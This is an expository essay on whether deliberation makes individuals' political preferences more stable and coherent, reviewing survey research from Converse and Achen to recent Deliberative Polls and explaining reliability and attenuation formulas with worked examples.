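# Does deliberation make individual preferences more coherent and stable?

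## What coherent and stable preferences are, and why deliberation might produce them

Political scientists, economists and psychologists mostly find out what people want by asking them. A respondent picks, rates or ranks options, and the researcher treats the answer as reporting a preference, a standing disposition to favour some options over others. This makes sense only if the answers have some stability and coherence. A preference is stable if the person gives the same answer on a second occasion when nothing relevant has changed. A set of preferences is coherent if they are consistent with one another and with the person's professed values and beliefs. Survey answers are often neither stable nor coherent. One proposed remedy is deliberation, which means weighing the reasons for and against the options, either alone or in moderated discussion with others.

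In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) use one teacher's answers to show how little a single survey answer may reveal. In May 1987, an interviewer for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey programme, asked the teacher about the proper level of government services. The teacher emphatically favoured more spending, saying the country faced a crisis in education. Asked again a month later, the teacher wanted cuts, said government had grown too big and did not mention schools.

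The teacher's two answers about government services could differ for three reasons. The teacher may have had no view and improvised an answer each time, may have had a settled view that a vague question measured badly in one interview, or may have changed sides during the month. Two interviews can't distinguish these explanations, because each could produce the same switch. A third interview can help a researcher tell them apart.

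### No opinion, or a noisy report of one

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reports interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the link over four years would have been weaker than the link over two.

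Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which a hard core of the public holds a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. If the hard core is 30 per cent of the public, 65 per cent of people will give the same answer to a two-sided question in two interviews, because half of the remaining 70 per cent will match by chance. The model fitted almost perfectly for one question, on the roles of government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electrical power. It fitted the other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. An answer from someone who holds no settled view became known as a nonattitude.

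Converse also found that opinions were less closely linked among the public than among candidates for Congress in 1958. He called this linkage "constraint," meaning how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. Positions on different domestic issues correlated at 0.53 on average among the candidates and 0.23 among a cross-section of the electorate. The correlations between domestic and foreign issues were 0.25 and 0.11, respectively. This fits his other finding, because an answer that varies at random cannot predict anything else very well.

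Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed Converse's data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If everyone has a fixed opinion, but vague questions and response categories add a random error to each answer, the correlation between interviews will be low, and equally low over two years and over four. So the flat pattern that Converse took as evidence of random answering fits stable opinions and poor questions just as well. When Achen estimated the error and corrected for it, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared. He added that Converse's candidates and citizens had answered differently worded questions, which weakens the comparison of their correlations.

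Each side has evidence about the source of the noise. Converse picked out people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview and found that their answers on it were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, so the same questions worked well enough for people who cared. Achen found only slight differences across the population in how well people understood the questions. The source of the noise affects how much deliberation can help. If many people have no opinion, a weekend of discussion could give them one, and their later answers should become much more stable. If the questions are at fault, people will still face the same vague wording after deliberating, and their answers can improve only to the extent that they have learned to read it more precisely.

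### Answers as samples of considerations

Zaller and Feldman disputed a premise shared by Converse and Achen, that a person normally has at most one attitude on an issue. They argued that most people hold "considerations" on both sides of most issues. A consideration is a reason for favouring one side, such as the thought of Pentagon waste when the question is about defence spending. When the interviewer asks, some of these come to mind, partly by chance and partly because the person has thought about them recently, and the respondent answers by averaging over them. On this account, the teacher may have held both thoughts, the failing schools and the bloated government, in both May and June, and answered differently because the considerations that came to mind had changed.

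Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, writes the idea out. Let a person's considerations on a policy vary with variance s², and let J of them come to mind independently. The answer is their mean,

V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_J) / J,

and its variance is s²/J. Someone who used to answer from one consideration and now draws four will see the typical swing in his answers (the standard deviation) fall by half. This is the main theoretical ground for expecting steadier answers from more thought.

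Zaller and Feldman imagine a person with 80 per cent of her considerations on the liberal side. If she bases each answer on a single consideration, she will give the same answer on two occasions 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she draws three and goes with the majority, the figure is 81 per cent, and with five it is 89 per cent. At least on a two-sided question, a person whose considerations split evenly will repeat his answer only half the time, however long he thinks.

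Constraint should rise too, because drawing on more considerations reduces the random variation that weakens correlations between answers. Suppose the variance between people's average positions is also s². Half the variation in one-consideration answers is then noise, and a true correlation of 0.50 between two issues is measured as 0.25. With four considerations behind each answer, it is measured as 0.40, though nobody has changed a belief. Blumenau also describes a more substantive route. A person who defends a higher tax on the rich by saying that the poor do not have enough to live on may notice that the same reason applies to unemployment benefit.

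All of this depends on extra thought bringing a wider range of reasons to mind. As Blumenau points out, if people recall the same few reasons every time, asking them for more will change little, even if those reasons do determine their answers.

Some direct evidence supports the sampling model. In the 1987 study, interviewers asked half of the respondents what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among people whose remarks across both interviews all favoured the same side, 87 to 96 per cent gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, 50 to 59 per cent did, though this group had only seven to eleven people per issue. Conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person's answer would change. People like the teacher seem to think of one side in May and the other in June, without noticing the conflict.

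In the newest contribution to this dispute, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) attribute unstable answers neither to respondents' lack of opinions nor to poor questions. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. The options were usually two profiles made up of listed attributes. On average across 53 surveys, 23 per cent of respondents switched answers, although a real change of mind is unlikely within a few minutes. Better question wording did not significantly reduce the switching. Neither did placing the same prompt before the question both times, which should have helped if recent cues decide which considerations come to mind.

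Jenke and King then told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked for a vote in each of four contests. Anyone trying to make the best choice as often as possible would pick A every time, but 45 per cent of respondents did not. They conclude that some randomness is intrinsic to human choice. I would be cautious about applying their 23 per cent to issues that people have lived with for years, since invented profiles give respondents little to base a choice on. But if Jenke and King are even partly right, some instability will remain however much people discuss an issue.

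### Reasons as causes and reasons as rationalizations

The sampling model belongs to a family that Blumenau calls "reasons-as-causes", in which people's attitudes follow from their reasons. He contrasts this with a "reasons-as-rationalizations" view, which he finds in the work of the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber and the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. In the second view, a person who hears "unemployment benefit" immediately feels for or against it, and looks for reasons only when someone wants a justification. The person then tends to favour reasons that support the initial reaction.

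On that view, thinking harder should do little for stability or constraint, because the attitude never depended on the reasons. It may make people more confident, and perhaps more extreme, as they find more arguments for the side they already favoured. Blumenau ran a survey experiment to distinguish between the two views.

The 1987 interviews are weaker evidence than they look that people's thoughts cause their answers. When respondents gave their thoughts after answering, the balance of those thoughts correlated with the answer at about 0.70. When they gave their thoughts first, the correlation was about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in coding the remarks, and they may be right. But the same gap would appear if people who answered first were then justifying their answers, and Zaller and Feldman accept that such correlations alone do not prove causation.

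Even if people reason only to justify views they already hold, deliberating with others may still change their preferences, because those who disagree will present opposing reasons. Blumenau therefore leaves open whether a public exchange of reasons has effects that solitary reflection lacks.

### What happens in a Deliberative Poll

Much of the evidence on deliberation with others comes from Deliberative Polls. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report on the first one, which was held in Manchester in April 1994 and dealt with crime.

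1. Interviewers questioned 869 people from a random sample of British electors, 74 per cent of those they approached. The respondents also filled in a questionnaire on crime policy.
2. The interviewers invited them to a weekend in Manchester a few weeks later, with expenses, £50 and a chance of being on television. The organisers supplied a booklet setting out the main proposals and the arguments on each side. In the end 301 people came.
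3. The participants talked in small groups with trained moderators, for five and a half hours in all. Chance decided who sat with whom, so people heard a wider range of views than they would among friends.
4. They put questions to panels of experts for three hours, and to MPs from the three main parties for two.
5. At the very end they filled in the same questionnaire again.

Luskin and colleagues wanted to find out what the public would think if it had more information and gave the subject more thought. They think "minimal attitudes", based on a little thought and information, are more common than true nonattitudes. A participant who switches sides between the two questionnaires therefore counts as having learned something, whereas the teacher's switch counts as a fault in the answers. To show that deliberation makes opinions more stable, a researcher has to go back to the participants after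 the event and ask again.

It is also hard to tell which part of the weekend produces any gain in coherence. Participants get information from the booklet and the panels, argue in the groups and later in the bar, and reflect by themselves. Many start weeks before they travel, by following the news and talking to their families. Blumenau calls this combination a compound treatment.

Participants in deliberation are also questioned repeatedly, which may by itself change their answers. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, but when the students answered the same questionnaire a week later, their answers were more logically consistent. Survey researchers call changes caused by having answered before "panel conditioning".

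The Manchester event had no randomly assigned control group. In several later Deliberative Polls, interviewers also telephoned a separate random sample at about the time the participants were finishing. This helps to rule out the week's news as the cause of a change, but not panel conditioning, because the people telephoned were answering for the first time.

### Which kind of coherence, and whose

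"More coherent" can mean several things, and a gain in one kind of coherence does not necessarily bring gains in the others. Some kinds apply to an individual's preferences and others only to a group's, so a group can become more coherent without it being clear that any of its members has.

| Kind of coherence | What it requires | Usual measure | Property of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | The same answer on a second asking | Test-retest correlation, or the share who repeat their answer | A person |
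| Attitude constraint | Positions on one issue predict positions on others | Correlations across people | A group, as usually measured |
| Value-policy consistency | Policy choices match the values and beliefs the person states | Fit between a person's ratings of values and of policies | A person |
| Single-peakedness | Everyone likes options less the further they lie from a favourite on one shared line | S, the largest share of the group whose rankings fit one line | A group only |
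| Resistance to framing | The same preference whichever wording or aspect comes first | Difference between answers under different frames | A person, though researchers often compare groups |
| Obedience to rules of choice | No contradictions, such as A over B, B over C and C over A | Number of violations | A person |

Single-peakedness is the clearest case of a group property because it concerns whether many people's rankings fit the same line. Any one person's strict ranking fits some line, since one can lay out the options in the order she ranks them.

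Constraint is harder to measure, because it concerns how one person's beliefs depend on each other, but the usual measure is a correlation across many people, which is higher when they combine opinions in the same way. Converse mentions the Shakers, a religious community that lived plainly and apart from the world, much like the Amish, yet prized labour-saving machinery and built an early washing machine. An observer who expects such sects to shun technology would find the Shakers inconsistent, though their beliefs made sense to them. Converse granted that he could not learn much about individuals' beliefs from his correlations, so he looked at stability. If ordinary voters held private systems of this kind, their answers should have been steady from one interview to the next, but people kept to the same side only somewhat more often than if they had tossed a coin.

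### Coherent, informed and one's own

None of the measures in the table shows that a person knows much about the subject, and a test of stability doesn't distinguish mistaken opinions from correct ones. Achen cites work by the political scientist W. Lance Bennett arguing that uninformed citizens may hold stable opinions precisely because they lack information, which leaves them open to the symbolic appeals of political leaders.

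Coherence also does not show that a person's views rest on reasons she has weighed and accepts. Converse thought that very few people work out a system of political ideas themselves, and that most who hold one get it in ready-made "packages", learning which ideas go together but not necessarily why. He expected that nearly all Americans of his day had picked up the idea that Communists were atheists, but that fewer than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

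The political elites whose coherent opinions he used as a yardstick may not be so different. Coppock and Green (2022) found that their elite sample lacked dynamic constraint, meaning that changing their minds on one issue did not lead them to change their minds on others. They suggest that elites may keep their positions consistent because others are more likely to criticize them for inconsistency.

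A Deliberative Poll also provides packages of a sort, because someone has to write the briefing booklet and decide which proposals and arguments to include. One participant may work out why two policies belong together, while another only learns that they do. If both give the same survey answers, they contribute equally to the correlation between views on the two policies.

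## Stability: whether people give the same answer when asked again

The correlation between people's answers before and after a Deliberative Poll is a poor test of whether the event makes answers more stable, because a researcher cannot tell from two surveys why a participant switched. Both persuasion and arbitrary answers lower the correlation, but only arbitrary answers are a fault that deliberation should correct.

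A high correlation can mislead too. If every participant moves up the scale by two points, the correlation is perfect, although everybody has changed their mind. The correlation falls only when people move relative to one another. A single correlation also mixes measurement error with true change. Smith and Stephenson point out in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments on the 1972, 1973, 1974, and 1978 General Social Surveys* that calculating the error and measuring the change are two distinct purposes for repeating questions.

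The average answer provides even less information about individuals. If 60 of 100 participants favour a policy at the end of the event and 60 favour it a year later, the average is unchanged, but as many as 80 people may have switched sides, 40 in each direction. Conversely, if everyone moved one point to the left at the event and one point back over the next year, the shift in the average would vanish, but the correlation between any two surveys would be perfect. So whether a shift in the average lasts is not evidence of how steady individuals' answers are.

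### How a third survey separates noise from change

Treat each answer as the sum of a person's real position and a random error. Test-retest reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real positions. If s₁₂ is the correlation between people's real positions at the first and second surveys, the correlation between their answers is

r₁₂ = √(ρ₁ρ₂) × s₁₂.

A correlation of 0.50 could therefore come from positions that didn't change, measured with a reliability of 0.50, or from perfectly reliable answers and a lot of real change.

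The sociologist David Heise described a way round this in 1969, and R Documentation's *heise* page offers a ready-made function for it. It needs a third survey, which supplies two more correlations:

r₂₃ = √(ρ₂ρ₃) × s₂₃ and r₁₃ = √(ρ₁ρ₃) × s₁₃.

Now assume that people's positions at the third survey depend on their positions at the first only through their positions at the second, so that s₁₃ = s₁₂ × s₂₃. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₂₃ and dividing by r₁₃ cancels everything except the reliability of the middle survey:

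ρ₂ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

If answers in three surveys correlate at 0.5 between neighbouring surveys and at 0.4 between the first and third, the reliability of the middle survey is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. Random error then accounts for 37.5 per cent of the variation in its answers. If reliability is the same in all three surveys, people's real positions correlate at 0.80 between neighbouring surveys (0.5 / 0.625), so people have also changed their minds somewhat.

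The method works because random error lowers a correlation equally over short and long intervals, while real change accumulates. The table gives four invented cases. In each case, reliability is constant and the correlation between the first two surveys is 0.50.

| What happens to real positions | r₁₂ | r₂₃ | r₁₃ | True reliability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
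| People change position between the first two surveys, then hold still | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People drift steadily | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| People change position between the first two surveys, then return to where they started | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

When nobody changes position, the result is the flat pattern that Converse and Achen argued about. The formula can't settle their argument, because people without opinions and people facing vague questions both give answers with random error. But it can show whether that error is smaller after deliberation.

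This requires the middle survey to come directly after deliberation, because the formula gives the reliability of that survey alone. With two surveys before an event and one after it, researchers would learn how reliable the answers were before anyone deliberated. Valera used a suitable arrangement in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* to evaluate training in a family planning method, with 74 adults taking a knowledge test once before the training and twice after it.

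Researchers also need a control group that answers the same questions on the same dates, because events outside the study can unsettle opinions. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* estimates that answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, were slightly more stable from 2008 to 2010 than from 2006 to 2008. It mentions the recession and Barack Obama's election as possible sources of the earlier instability. Deliberation makes answers more reliable only if ρ₂ is higher among participants than among controls.

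Even with a control group, the estimate can be wrong if the errors in one survey are related to those in another, as when someone remembers an arbitrary answer and repeats it. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, the estimates may also vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when real positions are unstable. With 301 participants, as in Manchester, chance could easily turn a correlation of 0.40 between the first and third surveys into 0.30 or 0.50. Even if the other two correlations were exactly right, the estimate could then be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83.

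The last case in the table matters most for deliberation. If an event changes people's minds and they later drift back to their old views, r₁₃ is higher than the formula assumes, so the formula counts their temporary change of mind as random error. In that row, the true reliability is 0.80 but the estimate is 0.31. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* finds that even minor departures from the assumed process of change can cause a large bias.

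It seems common for people's attitudes to change and then drift back. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (2021) contrasts "settled dispositions", where attitudes change temporarily and return to a baseline, with "active updating", where the changes persist. Researchers can distinguish the two by using two earlier answers to predict a person's latest one. If the more recent answer predicts better, people have updated; if both predict equally well, each is probably a noisy measure of the same lasting disposition. *Detecting Cultural Change* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reports such an analysis of 183 variables from the General Social Survey. About 40 per cent showed no evidence of active updating, and most of the others showed only weak evidence.

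Researchers could apply the same test to a Deliberative Poll. If participants' answers from the end of the event predict their answers a year later better than their answers from before it do, and by a wider margin than in the control group, the event has had a lasting effect on individuals' views.

### Reordering in two large online Deliberative Polls

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines how far deliberation changes people's positions relative to one another. Its main data come from two online Deliberative Polls held with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed bullying, harassment and moderation in the metaverse (shared virtual spaces). In 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Each participant joined up to four small-group sessions. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group that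 only filled in two surveys.

Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the order of respondents changed between surveys. For every pair of respondents, they checked whether the person who gave the higher rating in the first survey also did so in the second. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse their order as keep it. It doesn't change if everyone's rating rises or falls by the same amount.

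In the 2022 event, the median tau across 71 questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and participants had the lower figure on 69 questions (97 per cent). In 2023, the medians across 44 questions were 0.327 and 0.385, and participants had the lower figure on 41 (93 per cent). The effect is therefore very consistent in direction but modest in size, and much of the reordering happened without deliberation. The 2022 medians mean that about 62 of every 100 pairs kept their order among participants and 65 among controls, compared with 50 expected by chance. In 2023, the figures were 66 and 69.

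Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reordering among participants reflects "genuine reconsideration". It may, but tau would also have fallen if the event had confused some people and made their second answers more arbitrary. Any before-after correlation has this ambiguity. The control group rules out the passage of time and the repetition of the survey as explanations for the difference, but it can't show whether the participants' second answers were more or less reliable than the controls'.

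Another of their measures has the same weakness. They report that high initial ratings tended to fall and low ones to rise slightly more among participants than among controls. The measure is the correlation between a person's first answer and the subsequent change, with the sign reversed. It was 0.591 for participants and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. People who picked numbers at random in both surveys would score about 0.71, as Goyal and colleagues note, so noisier second answers from participants would also produce a difference in this direction.

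Extra random error should widen the spread of answers, so the change in spread is a partial check on whether deliberation made them noisier. In 2023 the median fall in variance was 9.3 per cent among participants and 5.8 per cent among controls, which is hard to explain if deliberation only added noise. In 2022 the variance fell by 4.0 per cent among participants and 6.8 per cent among controls, which is compatible with either more noise or more real disagreement among participants.

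Better evidence of persuasion comes from a third event, held in 2021, which had no control group but did have transcripts. In 116 groups, 617 participants from American colleges and universities discussed political reform, climate policy and economic policy. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate each of 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral towards (1) or supporting (2) the proposal being discussed. Groups whose statements averaged one point higher moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 opinion scale. Opinion shifts matched the views expressed in a group more closely when speakers backed those views with examples or anecdotes.

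Random error would not correlate with what people in the room had said. Some participants might have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly, but people who said nothing about a proposal also moved towards the views they heard, by 1.19 points. So some of the movement in that event was probably persuasion. But these figures are group averages, in which individual errors largely cancel out, so they can't show how much of one person's change was noise.

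Participants also became more willing to give an opinion. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 per cent among participants in 2022, and from 9.4 to 7.6 per cent among controls. In 2023 it fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among participants and hardly changed among controls. Some of these people may have formed a view where they previously had none, as Converse's account would predict. Tau excludes them because it requires a numerical answer in both surveys. Each event had only one survey after the deliberation, so we don't know whether these new opinions, or the other participants' opinions after deliberating, were more stable than random answers.

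### The effect of answering a survey twice

The controls in the Meta events did not deliberate with anyone, but the first survey may have made them think about the issues. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith (2009) explain panel conditioning this way in *Attitudes over time*, and Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) describe that paper's "cognitive stimulus" theory in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*. According to this theory, an interview raises a subject that a person has seldom considered, and afterwards she may think it over, discuss it with her family or follow the news about it more closely. By the next interview she has something closer to a real opinion, so her answers should be more consistent from then on, and she should say "don't know" less often.

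Sturgis and colleagues used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, and Pennay and colleagues count their results as evidence for such reflection. An earlier conference paper on the same panel, *Panel conditioning and scale reliability* (2004), reports that the reliability of political attitude questions rose between the first and second interviews but not after that. Most of the gain occurred among the people least engaged with politics. Reliability here means internal reliability, or how well a person's answers to related questions agree within one interview. Less random error would raise both this and test-retest reliability. But people may also notice how the questions relate and answer them more alike, without their answers becoming more stable over time.

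The British gain appeared at the second interview, which is when the organisers of a Deliberative Poll look for the effects of deliberation, and among people who had probably thought least about politics beforehand. So if participants in a Deliberative Poll give more reliable answers at the end of the weekend than at the beginning, some of the improvement might have come from answering the first questionnaire. Measuring how much requires a control group that has answered the same number of times.

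The baseline may be quite low, however. Pennay and colleagues looked for the predicted rise in consistency among 1,333 members of an Australian survey panel who had answered the same questions every July from 2018 to 2021. If opinions were becoming more stable, the correlations between answers in neighbouring years should have grown. They rose for 15 of the 28 questions and fell for 13, and only two of the rises and three of the falls were statistically significant.

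The Australian result doesn't necessarily contradict the British one. Nearly all of the Australian panel members had joined when the panel began in 2016, so they were used to surveys and may already have gained any benefit from a first interview. Pennay and colleagues also suggest that people reflect more between interviews when they expect to be asked about the subject again. Members of the British panel knew that interviewers would come back, while the Australians generally didn't know that a topic would be repeated. Participants in a Deliberative Poll are more like the British panel in this respect, because they know what they are about to discuss.

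Repeated answers can also be a sign of too little thought. The Australian panel members gave the same answer in all four years to an average of 10.7 of the 28 questions. Some of those attitudes were no doubt settled. But on the questions with a five-point scale, people most often repeated "agree" or its equivalent, and Pennay and colleagues suspect that some were agreeing to save effort, which survey researchers call "satisficing". They call it "freezing" when people stick to an earlier answer instead of reconsidering it. Both habits would raise the three-survey estimate, because a repeated error counts as a real position in the formula.

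Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, compared experienced survey respondents with novices. The novices said "don't know" significantly more often, but experience had no systematic effect on the preferences people expressed. Being surveyed may therefore make people more likely to answer without changing their preferences.

The controls' answers in the Meta events varied slightly less the second time, with variance falling on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 98 per cent in 2023. One possible reason is that the controls answered less randomly. Even if a drop in random error explained all of the typical fall in 2022 (6.8 per cent), a reliability of 0.50 would rise only to about 0.54. The controls may also have avoided the ends of the scale, in which case reliability might not have risen at all.

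### After the participants go home

America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019, has enough survey waves for a three-wave estimate. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up. The 523 participants, all registered voters, answered policy questions before the event, at the end of the weekend and again in July 2020. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires. Two later surveys, around the November 2020 presidential election, covered voting but not the policy questions, so the evidence on policy preferences stops ten months after the event.

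Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals that most divided Democrats from Republicans into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows participants' average scores. The last two columns give the standard deviation of individual changes, which measures how much those changes differed in direction and size. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the published standard errors by the square root of the number of participants.

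| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Spread of changes, before to end of weekend | Spread of changes, before to ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
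| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Most of the average shifts had faded by July 2020. On immigration, participants moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend but were only 0.34 points to the left of their starting point ten months later. Health was an exception, where almost all of a small shift remained. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with controls, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to disappear.

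Fishkin and colleagues do not think this slipping back defeats the purpose of a Deliberative Poll. In their view, the public's considered judgment is the one it reaches while the arguments are fresh, and people will naturally revert when they return to their usual news sources and friends, in this case during a bitter election campaign. This is a reasonable defence of using the polls to advise governments. It is less helpful for learning what an individual participant prefers, because her later answer differs from her considered one and resembles the answer she gave before deliberating.

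The event did have lasting effects of another kind. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. These results do not show that participants gave steadier answers to policy questions.

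The spread of individual changes gives a little more evidence on that. On every issue, it was smaller over the ten months than over the much shorter period that ended with the weekend, whereas steady drift should have made it grow with time. Some of the pattern reflects the two parties' supporters moving closer together at the event and then apart again, and some may come from noisier answers at the end of a tiring weekend. But it also fits the last case in the table of invented examples, in which people change their minds and then go back. If that happened here, the three-wave formula would understate how reliable participants' answers were.

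These results do not show whether deliberation made individuals' answers more stable. Testing that would require correlating the same people's answers from one survey to the next, separately for participants and controls. Researchers could do this for each of the 26 proposals, since both groups answered all three surveys.

A future event could survey both groups again within a week or two, before the effects of the discussion have had much time to fade. Organisers could even use Jenke and King's method and ask a few questions twice within the final questionnaire. If deliberation makes preferences more stable, participants should switch answers less often than controls who answer the same questionnaire.

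## Constraint: whether opinions on different issues come to fit together

Random error in people's answers also makes their opinions on different issues look less connected than they are. If measured constraint increases after deliberation, people may have connected their opinions, or they may only have answered more carefully.

Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence". Coppock and Green explain that he called constraint "static" when it linked a person's attitudes at a single point in time. Researchers who ask about several policies correlate the answers to each pair of questions and then average the correlations, of which there are 45 for ten questions.

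Two opinions may go together for logical, psychological or social reasons. Views on taxes, spending and the deficit are logically connected, because a government that cuts taxes and spends more will normally have to borrow more. Someone who thinks people are responsible for their own fortunes may oppose both unemployment benefit and debt relief, although neither position implies the other. Someone else may join a party because of its stand on abortion and later adopt its view of taxes.

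A correlation between opinions doesn't show which of these produced it, and deliberation could affect each one differently. Discussion may strengthen the logical links by making people notice, for example, that a budget doesn't add up. It may also teach people what each party stands for, or lead them to judge each policy separately and drop some of their party's positions.

### How error lowers a correlation

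Suppose again that each answer is the sum of a real position and a random error. If the errors on two questions are unrelated, they don't affect how far the answers vary together (the covariance). But they do widen the spread of answers to each question, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. The observed correlation is therefore

r = c × √(ρₓ × ρᵧ),

where c is the correlation between people's real positions on the two issues, and ρₓ and ρᵧ are the reliabilities of the two answers. This is known as the attenuation formula. The table applies it to some invented cases.

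| Case | Reliability of both answers | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Afterwards, if only the error falls | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Afterwards, if only the real positions align | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Afterwards, if the error falls and the real positions become less closely linked | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The correlation could therefore rise from 0.30 to 0.42 without any change in how people's beliefs fit together. It could also stay at 0.30 while the connection between their real positions weakened, if more careful answers offset the drop.

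The formula also applies to the gap Converse found between candidates for Congress (0.53) and the electorate (0.23) on domestic issues. If the candidates answered without error and the public's answers had a reliability of about 0.43, the real connections between opinions would have been equally strong in both groups.

Researchers can separate error from real alignment by asking several questions about each issue and fitting a model in which a person's answers depend on a latent, or unobserved, position on that issue. Suppose a survey asks two questions about crime and two about welfare, all equally reliable. If answers about the same issue correlate at 0.50 and answers about different issues at 0.30, the correlation between the latent positions is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If these figures rise to 0.70 and 0.42 after deliberation, the latent correlation is still 0.60, and the answers correlate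 more only because they contain less error.

Nepaul and Stern use a more elaborate model to follow five core political attitudes across repeated interviews with the same people. The model allows for lasting personal traits and for the influence of one attitude on another. They treat the answers as ordered categories because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "neutral" to "agree".

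The simple formula fails when the errors are related. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and if every statement in a survey favours the policy it describes, this habit pushes all the correlations upwards. *The Pragmatic American* examines this problem in research on crime. Several earlier studies had found no sizeable negative relationship between support for punishing offenders and support for rehabilitating them, which seemed to show that Americans were pragmatic and wanted both. *The Pragmatic American* suggests that this finding may be an artefact of wording all the questions in the same direction, and reports an experiment on question format with 826 members of an internet panel.

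The effect could be large. Suppose people's real views on punishment and rehabilitation correlate at −0.40 and their answers on each have a reliability of 0.50. Random error alone would reduce the observed correlation to −0.20. If the errors also correlated at 0.40 because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, the observed correlation would be zero. If participants then read the questions more carefully after a weekend of discussion, they might appear to have discovered a conflict between the two policies that they had seen all along.

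### Before and after the discussion

Gains in constraint appear most clearly in research on the National Issues Forums, a network for discussing major public issues. The network dates to 1981, and civic, educational and religious organisations run its forums throughout the United States (Democratic Audit, *A 35-year experiment in public deliberations*, 2014). *Increasing Political Sophistication Through Public Deliberation* (Gastil and Dillard, 1999) compared participants' questionnaires from before and after forums on seven issues and combined the results in a meta-analysis.

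A politics student's reading notes on the paper (2008) give more detail on its measures. The questionnaires came from forums held between 1991 and 1993, and asked about the choices set out in a booklet on each issue. Gastil and Dillard classed each choice as liberal or conservative. On health care, they counted keeping the existing system as conservative, and universal coverage and cost-cutting as liberal. They then looked for four kinds of change:

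- Coherence is the correlation among the questions that measure support for a single choice.
- Integration is the correlation between support for one liberal choice and another, or between one conservative choice and another.
- Differentiation is the extent to which people who support liberal choices oppose conservative ones, which appears as a negative correlation.
- Uncertainty is the frequency of "not sure" or "don't know" answers.

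After the forums, integration and differentiation rose and uncertainty fell. According to the student's notes, uncertainty fell on all seven issues and the results on differentiation were statistically significant for five of them, while coherence hardly changed. In *Political Deliberation*, a review of the field, Myers and Mendelberg (2013) describe the gains in integration and differentiation as modest.

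Less random error would explain part of this pattern, because it strengthens both positive and negative correlations. But it should also have raised coherence, since the questions about a single choice contain random error too. If coherence really stayed the same, some of the gain probably came from people's views on different choices becoming more closely aligned. A weaker habit of agreeing couldn't explain the rise in integration, because it would have lowered that correlation.

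The fall in uncertainty makes the correlations before and after the forum harder to compare. A person who answered "don't know" before the forum and gave an opinion afterwards is counted only in the second set, unless the researchers exclude her from both. She may have formed a view that fits her others. Or she may have felt that she ought to have an opinion after an evening's discussion, as the student's notes suggest, and given one that she didn't hold after the forum ended.

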